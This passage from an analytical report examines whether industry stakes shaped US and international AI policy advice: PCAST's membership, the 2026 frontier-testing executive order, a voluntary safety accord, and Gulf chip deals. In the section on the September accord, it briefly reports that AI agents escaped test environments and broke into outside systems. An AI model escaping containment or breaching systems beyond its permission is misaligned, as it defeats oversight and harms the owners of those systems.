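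### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on protecting power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for the board. Mayorkas appointed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. He said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta and Elon Musk's X.

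He also appointed people who would not profit from weak rules, including civil rights leaders, researchers, a mayor and a governor. The board therefore represented a wider range of interests than a panel of rival developers would have. However, the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary exempt such boards from the open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), and the board met in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei or a civil rights leader ever challenged Altman.

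The department published the board's only framework in November 2024. It set out separate responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It recommended that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure.

The framework was entirely voluntary, which is what one would expect if the companies had influenced it, since they shared an interest in avoiding binding rules. But the department had little power to bind AI developers anyway, and the board could only advise. The framework also included a request for independent assessments, which a purely self-interested group might have left out because they would subject developers to some cost and outside scrutiny.

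On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department's acting secretary ended memberships on all of the department's advisory committees. The framework had existed for barely two months, too short to show whether companies would follow it.

### The UN's two panels

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from government, universities, civil society and companies. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and the members included Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. All the members served as individuals, so Manyika did not officially represent Google, though he still worked there.

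The body's final report, in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a global fund and four other measures. The body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may well have preferred that outcome, since an agency could eventually have inspected their models. But large governments were also reluctant to give the UN such powers and could have blocked an agency whatever the report recommended.

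UN member states acted on the proposals for a panel and a dialogue. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

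These rules allow people who work for AI companies to serve, but limit how many seats one company can hold and require members to declare their interests at the start. The panel also has a narrower task than its predecessor, because it summarises evidence for governments without recommending policies. An employee of an AI developer could still understate a risk, but would have less opportunity to argue for a particular rule. However, governments may also get less help with the choices they find hardest.

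### Who sits on PCAST

PCAST also advises on policy, and its members have much larger stakes. R&D World (2026) put the combined wealth of nine of the thirteen members at about $883 billion and described how each of their businesses depends on AI.

| Members | Business | Main stake in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Jensen Huang and Lisa Su** | Nvidia and AMD | Chip sales; data centres and AI bring in nearly 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue |
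| **Michael Dell** | Dell Technologies | More than $43 billion of AI server orders still to fill |
| **Larry Ellison and Safra Catz** | Oracle | A partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years |
| **Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg** | Google and Meta | Both companies develop AI models and spend heavily on data centres |
| **Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam** | Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm | Investments in AI companies; Andreessen's firm holds OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
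| **David Friedberg** | The Production Board | Investments in farming and biotechnology companies, some of which use AI |
| **Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard** | Oklo and Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Demand for electricity from data centres |
| **John Martinis** | University of California, Santa Barbara, and Qolab | A quantum computing start-up, less exposed to AI rules |

Nvidia competes with AMD, and Google with Meta and Oracle. But many members also buy from or invest in one another. Oklo has an agreement to supply nuclear power for Meta's data centres, Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion and agreed to buy its electricity, and Dell sells servers built around Nvidia's chips. An executive who publicly attacked another member's position might be attacking a customer. Nvidia and AMD also work together in the Semiconductor Industry Association. Su chairs its board, and the Revolving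 Door Project notes that the association lobbies for narrow export controls.

The council doesn't include Musk, Altman or any Anthropic executive, but some of its members would profit if those executives' companies succeeded. Oracle needs OpenAI to pay for its data centres, and Google is a large shareholder in Anthropic. Even so, Brin is unlikely to argue for what Amodei would. Anthropic wants strict duties on frontier developers, and Google has no reason to make that case because it would have to meet those duties too. The council therefore lacks the company most likely to disagree with the others on this issue.

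The White House did not explain the omissions. Anthropic's poor relations with Trump officials could account for its absence, and the first list was not meant to be complete. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that Trump could name as many as 11 more people (*Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*). The correct number is probably nine, because the 24-member limit in Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register, includes the co-chairs. Either number leaves room for Altman, Amodei and several academics.

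### Scientists and chief executives

Earlier councils had far more academics. Scientific American counted 19 academic researchers among Biden's 28 members, not including the chairs, and 7 among 13 in Trump's first term. Taylor counted 8 of 15 for the first Trump council, apparently using a different method. Both found only one university scientist on the new list, Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. He also has a business interest as co-founder and chief technology officer of Qolab.

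Companies' representatives used to be mainly research directors and chief technology officers, according to Taylor, and only two chief executives served on the first Trump council. Most of the new members run or have run major companies, so they have more money at stake and probably less first-hand knowledge of safety tests.

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that nearly every PCAST member has a direct financial stake in the policies the council is supposed to advise on (Rock-Torcivia, *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*, 2026). That is accurate for AI. The Revolving Door Project also claimed, wrongly, that the members lack technical expertise. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and plasma physics, respectively. Su, Brin and Huang belong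 to the National Academy of Engineering (National Academies, *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). The council's real weakness is its narrow expertise. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, objected in March that it had no biologist, and seven months later the administration asked it about biosecurity.

Evans was not surprised by the choices, because presidents have always picked members who reflect their priorities. AI and quantum computing were Trump's top research priorities, so the members probably did not have to persuade him to care about AI.

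### Missing records

Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025 but took fourteen months to name its outside members. In February 2026, Foushee and her colleagues complained that they could find no public record of its progress or membership, and asked for a formal account of its plans. Rock-Torcivia reported in March that the first recommendations were due within 90 days, which would have meant late June. Trump's order sets no such deadline, though it requires the council to meet regularly.

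Searches found no later appointments, minutes, ethics waivers, financial disclosures by members or recommendations on AI up to early December 2026. The administration had cancelled the full council's first scheduled meeting, in November. Some of these records may exist without being public, because unpaid advisers can usually file confidentially and subcommittees can meet in private. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, as Scientific American explains, and staff at a federally funded research centre largely write its reports. The council could therefore be preparing advice even though the full council has never met. The staff might also make that advice less partial than the council's membership suggests.

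The absence of waivers is harder to interpret. Members of earlier councils usually served as special government employees (SGEs). If the new members do too, Huang, Zuckerberg and the other large shareholders would probably need waivers before advising on a rule that affects only a few AI developers. They would not have needed waivers so far if they serve as industry representatives, as Sacks may, or if they have not yet advised on a matter that narrow.

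Biden's council shows that a body with industry members can be much more open. The minutes of its April 2024 meeting, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (PCAST, 2024), name the participants, including Su and scientists or executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) announced a November meeting weeks in advance and invited the public to register or watch online.

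That council also had a nine-member working group on generative AI. According to *PCAST*, an online summary of the group's work, a physicist and a mathematician led the group, and four members came from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and AMD. The group heard from outside experts in public and invited anyone to send up to five pages of advice. The companies contributed their knowledge of the technology without leading the group or holding a majority.

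### The report on AI risk

PCAST received its first known assignment on AI safety on October 15, 2026, when Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials, agreed to commission a report from it on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

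The third subject is the most sensitive for the members. It could include who must test a model, whether outsiders can inspect the results and who pays when something goes wrong. Brin and Zuckerberg would advise on duties for their own companies, and Andreessen on duties for companies his firm partly owns.

Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, was chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2026, when the agency appealed its defeat in an antitrust case against Meta. Nothing suggests that the case affects the report, or that the report will affect the case, but a published list of recusals would help outsiders assess this kind of overlap.

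### Did the rivals disagree?

No company member is known to have formally dissented from the advice of any of the four bodies. PCAST has published no advice, so its members have not had the chance. The other three sought agreement on a joint document, which tends to remove disagreements before publication. Executives may have argued over drafts and still signed the final version.

The three finished reports contain little that would have hurt all the companies. None proposed requiring every frontier developer to hold a licence or breaking up the largest technology companies. This fits the prediction that rivals will not correct one another where they share an interest. It is weak evidence, though, because the bodies had limited tasks. Nobody asked the security commission to reform competition law, and the Homeland Security board was writing guidance for infrastructure. Even committees without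 company members avoid proposals that governments are certain to reject.

A better test would compare early drafts with the final text. If officials or academics had proposed mandatory audits and company members had removed the proposal, the advice would look much more suspect than if nobody had raised the idea. EPIC won access to the security commission's records, so that comparison is at least partly possible for the commission. The Homeland Security board met in private, which left much less to compare.

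### PCAST and the four questions

At least twelve of the council's thirteen members have a substantial stake in AI. It is much less clear whether they took part in advising on AI policy, because there is no public evidence that the council has given any such advice.

Several members had access to officials in other ways. The Revolving Door Project quotes an interview Huang gave the podcaster Joe Rogan before joining PCAST. Huang said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him to call whenever he needed the president, and that officials were available every time he called. The project calls the council a way for members to lobby without lobbyists, but Huang evidently didn't need a council seat to reach the president's closest advisers.

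Some AI companies without seats on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) also have access to the White House. A photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* shows Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, with Zuckerberg, Huang and Su. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with the task force in December on the same deadlines for hiring outside auditors and taking other voluntary safety steps. The six were Google, Meta and Nvidia, which have people on PCAST, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), which do not.

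Since March 2026, policy has moved towards somewhat more oversight, but in a voluntary form acceptable to the members, so the change can be read as either against their interests or in line with them. PCAST as a body probably had no part in it, because the task force negotiated directly with the companies. The government would very likely have made the same decisions if Trump had never named the thirteen members, but it might have decided differently if those executives had had no other way to reach him.

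The report on AI risk will be the first real test of whether members' interests distort the council's advice. The members share an interest in voluntary commitments, limited liability and federal rules that override state laws. A report that recommended all three without discussing the objections would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of distortion, since Trump's officials already favoured much the same approach. A recommendation for mandatory outside testing that covered Google and Meta would be evidence against distortion. The report's treatment of open-weight models will also be useful evidence, because limits on them would hurt Meta and Nvidia more than Google. If the report defends open models without mentioning that people can remove their safeguards, the rivals on the council will have failed to correct a one-sided claim.

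## US rules for testing frontier AI, May to December 2026

On May 21, 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on testing frontier AI models a few hours before the ceremony, reportedly because of a phone call from David Sacks, the co-chair of PCAST. PCAST had not yet advised anyone on testing AI models. Someone leaked the draft order, so researchers can compare what officials had planned before the call with what Trump signed on June 2, a clearer comparison than research on influence usually allows.

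### What the draft proposed

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic announced it in April and gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities and also restricted it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

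The White House began to control access to Mythos without any written rules. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that it stopped Anthropic from sharing the model with more companies but did not scrutinise OpenAI's plans as closely. In May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

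By the third week of May officials had settled on something milder. Most of the draft executive order concerned the government's own defences against hackers. The contested part was a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before other partners received them. Officials could use that time to find and fix weaknesses that hackers might exploit. The draft left open what would happen if a model proved too dangerous, according to *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026).

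Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported the voluntary scheme. Others in the industry wanted the government to have 14 days instead of 90.

### Who called the president, and when

On Tuesday, May 19, the White House gave industry officials a summary of the order. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and two other officials had also briefed Sacks, who signalled that he could accept it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, citing the Washington Post. On Wednesday the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks began to warn that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory.

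David Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning and argued that companies were already cooperating, and that government reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China (Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). The White House called off the ceremony for the AI order about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, which he did not specify, and that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

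The evidence for Sacks's call is fairly good. Cai and colleagues cited a senior White House official and two other people, and Sacks later publicly described some of the discussions he had joined. But the official, who complained that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order, was plainly annoyed and may have exaggerated the call's effect.

Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. The Washington Post reported that they also called Trump and helped convince him. Musk replied on X that this was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg's call, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026).

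These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Meta do not deny that conversations took place, but they deny that these came before Trump's decision. Trump decided on Thursday morning, so whether a call that morning could have influenced him depends on its exact time. White House phone records could settle the question.

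Executives could also have worked through other people. Semafor reported, again citing unnamed sources, that the industry's push succeeded because Musk and others won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Meta's denial covers only what Zuckerberg said to Trump, so it would still be true if Meta's lobbyists had talked to those officials that week.

### What changed by June 2

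Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order. They met on June 1, with Sacks joining by phone, and Trump approved a new version that night (WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the signed text. The table compares the parts that matter to AI developers.

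| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing window** | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| **Participation** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Licensing** | Nothing in the section authorises mandatory licences or approval | Same wording |
| **Models covered** | Those above a threshold of hacking ability, as judged by the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) using classified tests | Same wording |
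| **Commerce Department's role** | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the head of that institute |

The shorter window is the only substantive change. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* described the new version as significantly pared back and listed the licensing clause among its features, but the draft already included that clause. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two texts nearly identical.

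The window is a maximum and companies do not have to take part, so a developer could have offered the government 14 days even under the May draft. The limit still matters because officials would probably ask for the full period, and a company that wants federal contracts might be reluctant to refuse. If a developer spends 30 days on its own final checks while the government tests the same model, a 30-day government review adds no delay, but a 90-day review adds 60 days. Sacks similarly called the change a "game changer" that would let companies comply without delaying new models.

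Officials lost two-thirds of the time they would have had to find flaws and help banks and hospitals fix them. But the longer window also had drawbacks for the public. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the draft but doubted whether the Commerce Department's testing centre had the staff to review every model that might arrive in 90 days. They noted that companies had released six models in a recent three-month period. An industry source also asked Axios whether a long period of government access would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to test it themselves.

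Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the new version a "minor win" for the industry. He concluded in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war". Cooksey is right that most of the order survived, but the industry had wanted the window cut by 76 days and got a cut of 60.

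### How much of this was Sacks's doing

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credited Sacks with the shorter window. Relying on unnamed sources, it also reported that he had kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, had pushed with another White House official for the clause on licensing, and had secured agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models.

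All three features were already in the May draft. Sacks may have won them in earlier negotiations, since he took part in a review of the order before the planned signing. Someone friendly to him may also have credited him with other people's work. Only the shorter window can have resulted from events between May 21 and June 2, and companies had asked for it before Sacks called Trump.

Sacks also wrote on X that the people in his discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a real leap in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to small updates of existing models. The order does not contain this limit, and it lets the head of the NSA decide which models it covers. If the NSA follows the agreement Sacks described, he influenced the policy more than a comparison of the two texts can show. Outsiders would struggle to check this because the tests are classified.

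Sacks's fear that voluntary testing would become mandatory was reasonable, especially after Hassett's remark about licences. The licensing clause only stops officials from treating this part of the order as permission to require licences, so Congress or a later president could still introduce them. Cutting the window to 30 days addressed his other complaint, about delay, which was the one that cost companies money, but it did nothing to prevent testing from becoming mandatory.

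### Other explanations for the cancellation

One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". That fits his record, which includes revoking Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. It helps explain why Sacks's call worked, but not why Trump had been ready to sign the order on Wednesday or why he signed nearly the same text in June.

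Embarrassment over who would attend the ceremony may have contributed to the delay. Four people told Cai and colleagues that it was partly due to chief executives being unable to come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all planned to send less senior people. This would be a good reason to postpone the ceremony, but it would not have required a shorter testing window.

Agencies were also competing for control. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep the lead, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Some in the industry asked why the Treasury would run a new clearinghouse for software flaws when other agencies knew more about the subject. The June version of the order left the division of work almost unchanged, which suggests that these disputes were not what had stopped it earlier. The Treasury kept the clearinghouse, the NSA kept the final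 say on which models to cover, and the Commerce Department gained only a mention of its secretary.

Politics probably explains the revival better than it explains the cancellation. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of Trump had written to Trump that week to ask for mandatory testing. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Bessent also had a diplomatic reason, because he could not explore a similar framework with China until the administration settled its own policy.

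### What each company stood to gain

Anthropic and OpenAI could support the draft more easily than a developer rushing out a product, because a government review would have changed less for them. Both already kept their best hacking models from the public and had agreements with CAISI to test models before release. Anthropic also had reason to prefer a settled procedure to the improvised one that was limiting its sales of Mythos. Federal testing might reassure cautious customers such as banks. Neither company was necessarily insincere about safety, but their support for testing was no more disinterested than opposition to it.

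The draft could have hurt or helped Meta and xAI. A 90-day wait sets back a company trying to catch up. But the scheme covered only models with exceptional hacking ability, so at first it might have slowed only Anthropic and OpenAI. If Musk and Zuckerberg did oppose it, they gave up that advantage, perhaps because they expected their own models to reach the threshold soon or because they objected to the scheme in principle. CSIS names xAI but not Meta among the companies that already had testing agreements, so the scheme might have changed more for Meta.

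Sacks had sold his stakes in both of those companies. The start-ups in which he kept an interest mostly build on other companies' models, and a two-month delay in releasing a new model would cost them a little. He therefore had a much weaker financial motive to oppose such a delay than to override state AI laws.

### Whether the calls distorted the order

Sacks had a remote stake and took part. Policy moved in the direction most of the industry wanted. The evidence about whether it would have moved anyway is better than in any of the earlier cases, because officials had already finished the text and invited the guests. Trump would very probably have signed an order with a 90-day window if not for the events of that Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

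So informal advice probably changed a safety rule, but it distorted the rule only if Sacks would have given different advice without his investments. Earlier in May he had said on his podcast that government approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already holding back models like Mythos. People with no investments in AI shared some of his worries. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the signed order partly because it tried to avoid mandatory licensing, which he considered deeply concerning.

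It remains unexplained why Sacks, who had seemed content with the draft, objected to it overnight and took the industry's concerns to the president. If an executive persuaded him on the evening of May 20, that executive's stake could have distorted the order even if Sacks believed what he told Trump. A list of the people he spoke to that day would be more useful for investigating this than a list of his shares.

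Ethics law may not have applied to the call, since Sacks had given up his White House post in March. It is more likely to have applied to his part in the June 1 meeting. If he was a special government employee through PCAST, he would probably have needed a new waiver to help revise a testing scheme for a handful of developers.

Companies on the other side were eventually heard. According to WIRED, executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that models were becoming too powerful to put off an order forever, and Trump signed once he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days. This is roughly how rival advisers should correct one another. It worked because the cancellation was public and easy to reverse. If Sacks had called a week earlier, before the invitations went out, the companies that supported the draft might never have known there was anything to correct.

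### The accord of September 29

By September the companies were in a weaker position. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems. On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page agreement on "super intelligence", the term he now wanted the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

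Six company leaders signed it with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four commitments as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord originally set no dates. On December 3 the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies, and Stan set them out.

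| Commitment | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical controls** | Announce a plan and timetable | December 31, 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| **Internal monitoring** | Form a team to monitor the safety of its models | December 31, 2026 |
| **Independent audit** | Hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| **Board oversight** | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | January 31, 2027 |

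The deadlines make it easier to check whether companies follow the accord, since anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and a company that ignores the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", faces no penalty.

Each AI company will write its own minimum standards and pay an auditor to assess only whether its controls work, so a developer with weak standards could pass its audit honestly. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law sets the accounting rules and punishes false accounts.

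Reactions followed people's earlier views. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of trusting companies so much when they had just disclosed hacking incidents. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also noted that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that investors at a technology festival in San Francisco the following week were delighted with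 the government's approach, which suggests they did not expect the accord to cost much.

### The officials who oversee it

Trump said at the signing that he would consult the industry and then choose someone to oversee the accord. In early October he gave the job of dealing with AI companies to the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group has no budget and no statutory powers of its own. It answers to Trump and Wiles.

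Three of the four have worked in business or finance. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. Michael was a senior executive at Uber and then invested in start-ups. Clayton chaired the board of Apollo, a large investment firm, between two periods in government. Ferguson was Virginia's solicitor general before he joined the FTC.

Officials who used to work for a company may no longer have a financial stake in it. Kupor, for example, would still have one if he had kept an interest in Andreessen Horowitz's funds, but not if he had sold everything. All four hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so they file public financial reports, unlike Sacks and Musk. They also cannot use the lighter rules for temporary officials. In principle, this makes the task force easier to hold to account than the people who called Trump in May.

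Ferguson has a different kind of conflict. The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, over the agents that escaped from test environments. In early October Stan reported that formal demands were expected within weeks. Ferguson was present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, and he now helps lead the group that oversees it.

Ferguson's two roles could interfere with each other, though this is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense because none of his private interests is involved. A company under investigation may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request from its investigator, and Ferguson may be reluctant to bring a case that makes the president's accord look like a failure. The four other signatories are not named as targets, so they can negotiate with him more freely than OpenAI and Anthropic can.

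The problem is most practical in accident reporting. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures, according to Stan, and the group has told companies that it will not tolerate late warnings. Prompt reports would be valuable, but a company's lawyers may advise it to disclose as little as possible if a recipient could use the report in a lawsuit. The White House could reduce this risk by keeping Ferguson away from reports by companies that the FTC is investigating, or by limiting how the FTC may use them.

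### The independence of the testing centre

The government's AI testing center has become less separate from the White House. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

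An innocent reason to want this is that a president who has to decide what to do about a dangerous model needs to hear about it quickly. The centre was also never independent in the way a court is, because its staff work for a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss.

Still, the arrangement worries people because in May Sacks could reach Trump without going through the staff who had written the order. If White House officials can also see test results early and comment on them, an executive who dislikes a result could call them before the centre finishes its work. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone has changed a finding, but it would be harder to tell if someone did, because an informal reporting line leaves fewer documents than a formal one. The arrangement might also hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, because a favourable test is worth less to their customers if people suspect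 that the White House influenced it.

### Why rivals split over the order and agreed on the accord

The order's threshold and waiting period would have affected a company with a dangerous model ready for release more than one that was a year behind. The accord has neither. Google and xAI can each write standards that suit them and release models without waiting for permission. Six competitors could therefore sign it without any of them putting itself at a disadvantage.

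They also shared an interest in showing that they could regulate themselves. In 2026, lawmakers were drafting bills that would require audits of the largest developers or let the government block unsafe models, and a voluntary accord gives Congress a reason to wait. Rivals are least likely to correct one another when they share an interest like this, and the people who objected in September, such as Jia, came from outside the industry.

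All six signatories had a stake in the accord and took part in making it, at least by signing. The accord also favored their shared interest. But it is hard to argue that they diverted Trump from a stricter policy. He had already chosen voluntary testing in June, and on the morning of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Nobody has leaked an earlier draft of the accord, as someone did with the order, so there is no sign that a company got a tougher commitment removed.

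Anthropic had the most reason to refuse to sign the accord, since it has argued for binding rules and would gain commercially if they applied to its rivals. Amodei may have signed because refusing would have further damaged his company's poor relations with the White House. He also gave up little, because the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. If Congress does so, the six signatories will already have auditors and monitoring teams in place, while a smaller developer will have to start paying for them. Such a law could still benefit the public, but small developers, none of which signed the accord, would be better placed than the signatories to identify its costs.

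## Chip exports and AI talks with the Gulf and China

Chip exports and AI diplomacy involve foreign governments, whose officials can have business interests of their own. In 2025, people with private stakes helped negotiate chip sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and urged Trump to let Nvidia sell to China. In 2026, executives travelled and dined with Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, while officials discussed AI safety.

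### The deal in Abu Dhabi

On May 15, 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced a campus of AI data centres there that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building in the country. If each chip cost $35,000, the sales would be worth $17.5 billion a year.

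The Commerce Department had just withdrawn a Biden rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including the UAE. A week after Trump's visit, OpenAI announced that it would run a one-gigawatt data centre on the campus, which G42 would build. Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank were partners.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. When he met Trump at the White House in March 2025, he could speak both for his country and for companies that wanted the chips.

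American ideas about conflicts of interest don't fit this case well, because the ruling family and the state invest together. For example, a state fund and G42 founded MGX. The UAE wants AI to replace some of its oil income, so it would almost certainly have sought the chips even if someone else had chaired G42. Tahnoon's two roles were more of a problem for the US government, which now had to rely partly on security assurances from a man whose company would receive the chips. US officials had worried for years about G42's links to Chinese companies, including Huawei, though G42 said it had cut them.

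### Sacks, OpenAI and Musk

David Sacks helped negotiate for the United States under a White House ethics waiver for his AI investments. He argued that if the United States refused to sell chips to the Gulf states, they would buy from Huawei. He also thought smuggling would be easy to detect, because an inspector could visit a data centre and count the two-ton server racks.

Counting racks would show whether someone had moved the chips, but not who was using them. A Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet without the chips leaving Abu Dhabi. Customer checks could catch some of these rentals. The deal was supposed to include security conditions, but the governments did not publish the full terms.

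A New York Times investigation in September 2025 reported that some Trump officials thought it improper for a working venture capitalist to help broker the deal. Sacks had no publicly known stake in G42, and his firm, Craft Ventures, mostly backed software start-ups that would gain little from more data centres in the Gulf. The objection is stronger if Craft might later raise money from Emirati investors, because section 208 does not cover a mere hope of future business.

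The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Elon Musk was angry to learn that OpenAI would be part of the project, and told G42 officials that Trump would not approve it unless xAI was included. Trump and his aides reviewed the terms after Musk complained, but went ahead anyway. The account relies on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, Musk used his access as a White House adviser in an unsuccessful attempt to benefit his own company.

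Musk's complaint also shows a limit on what rivals can correct, because he objected to who would get the data centre and not to whether 500,000 chips a year was safe. Most American developers could hope to use the campus or raise money from its owners, so few had a commercial reason to challenge the whole deal. Anthropic had warned about the risks of building advanced AI in the Gulf, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo that Wired published in July 2025 that the company would seek Gulf investment despite his discomfort about enriching dictators.

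### The investment in World Liberty

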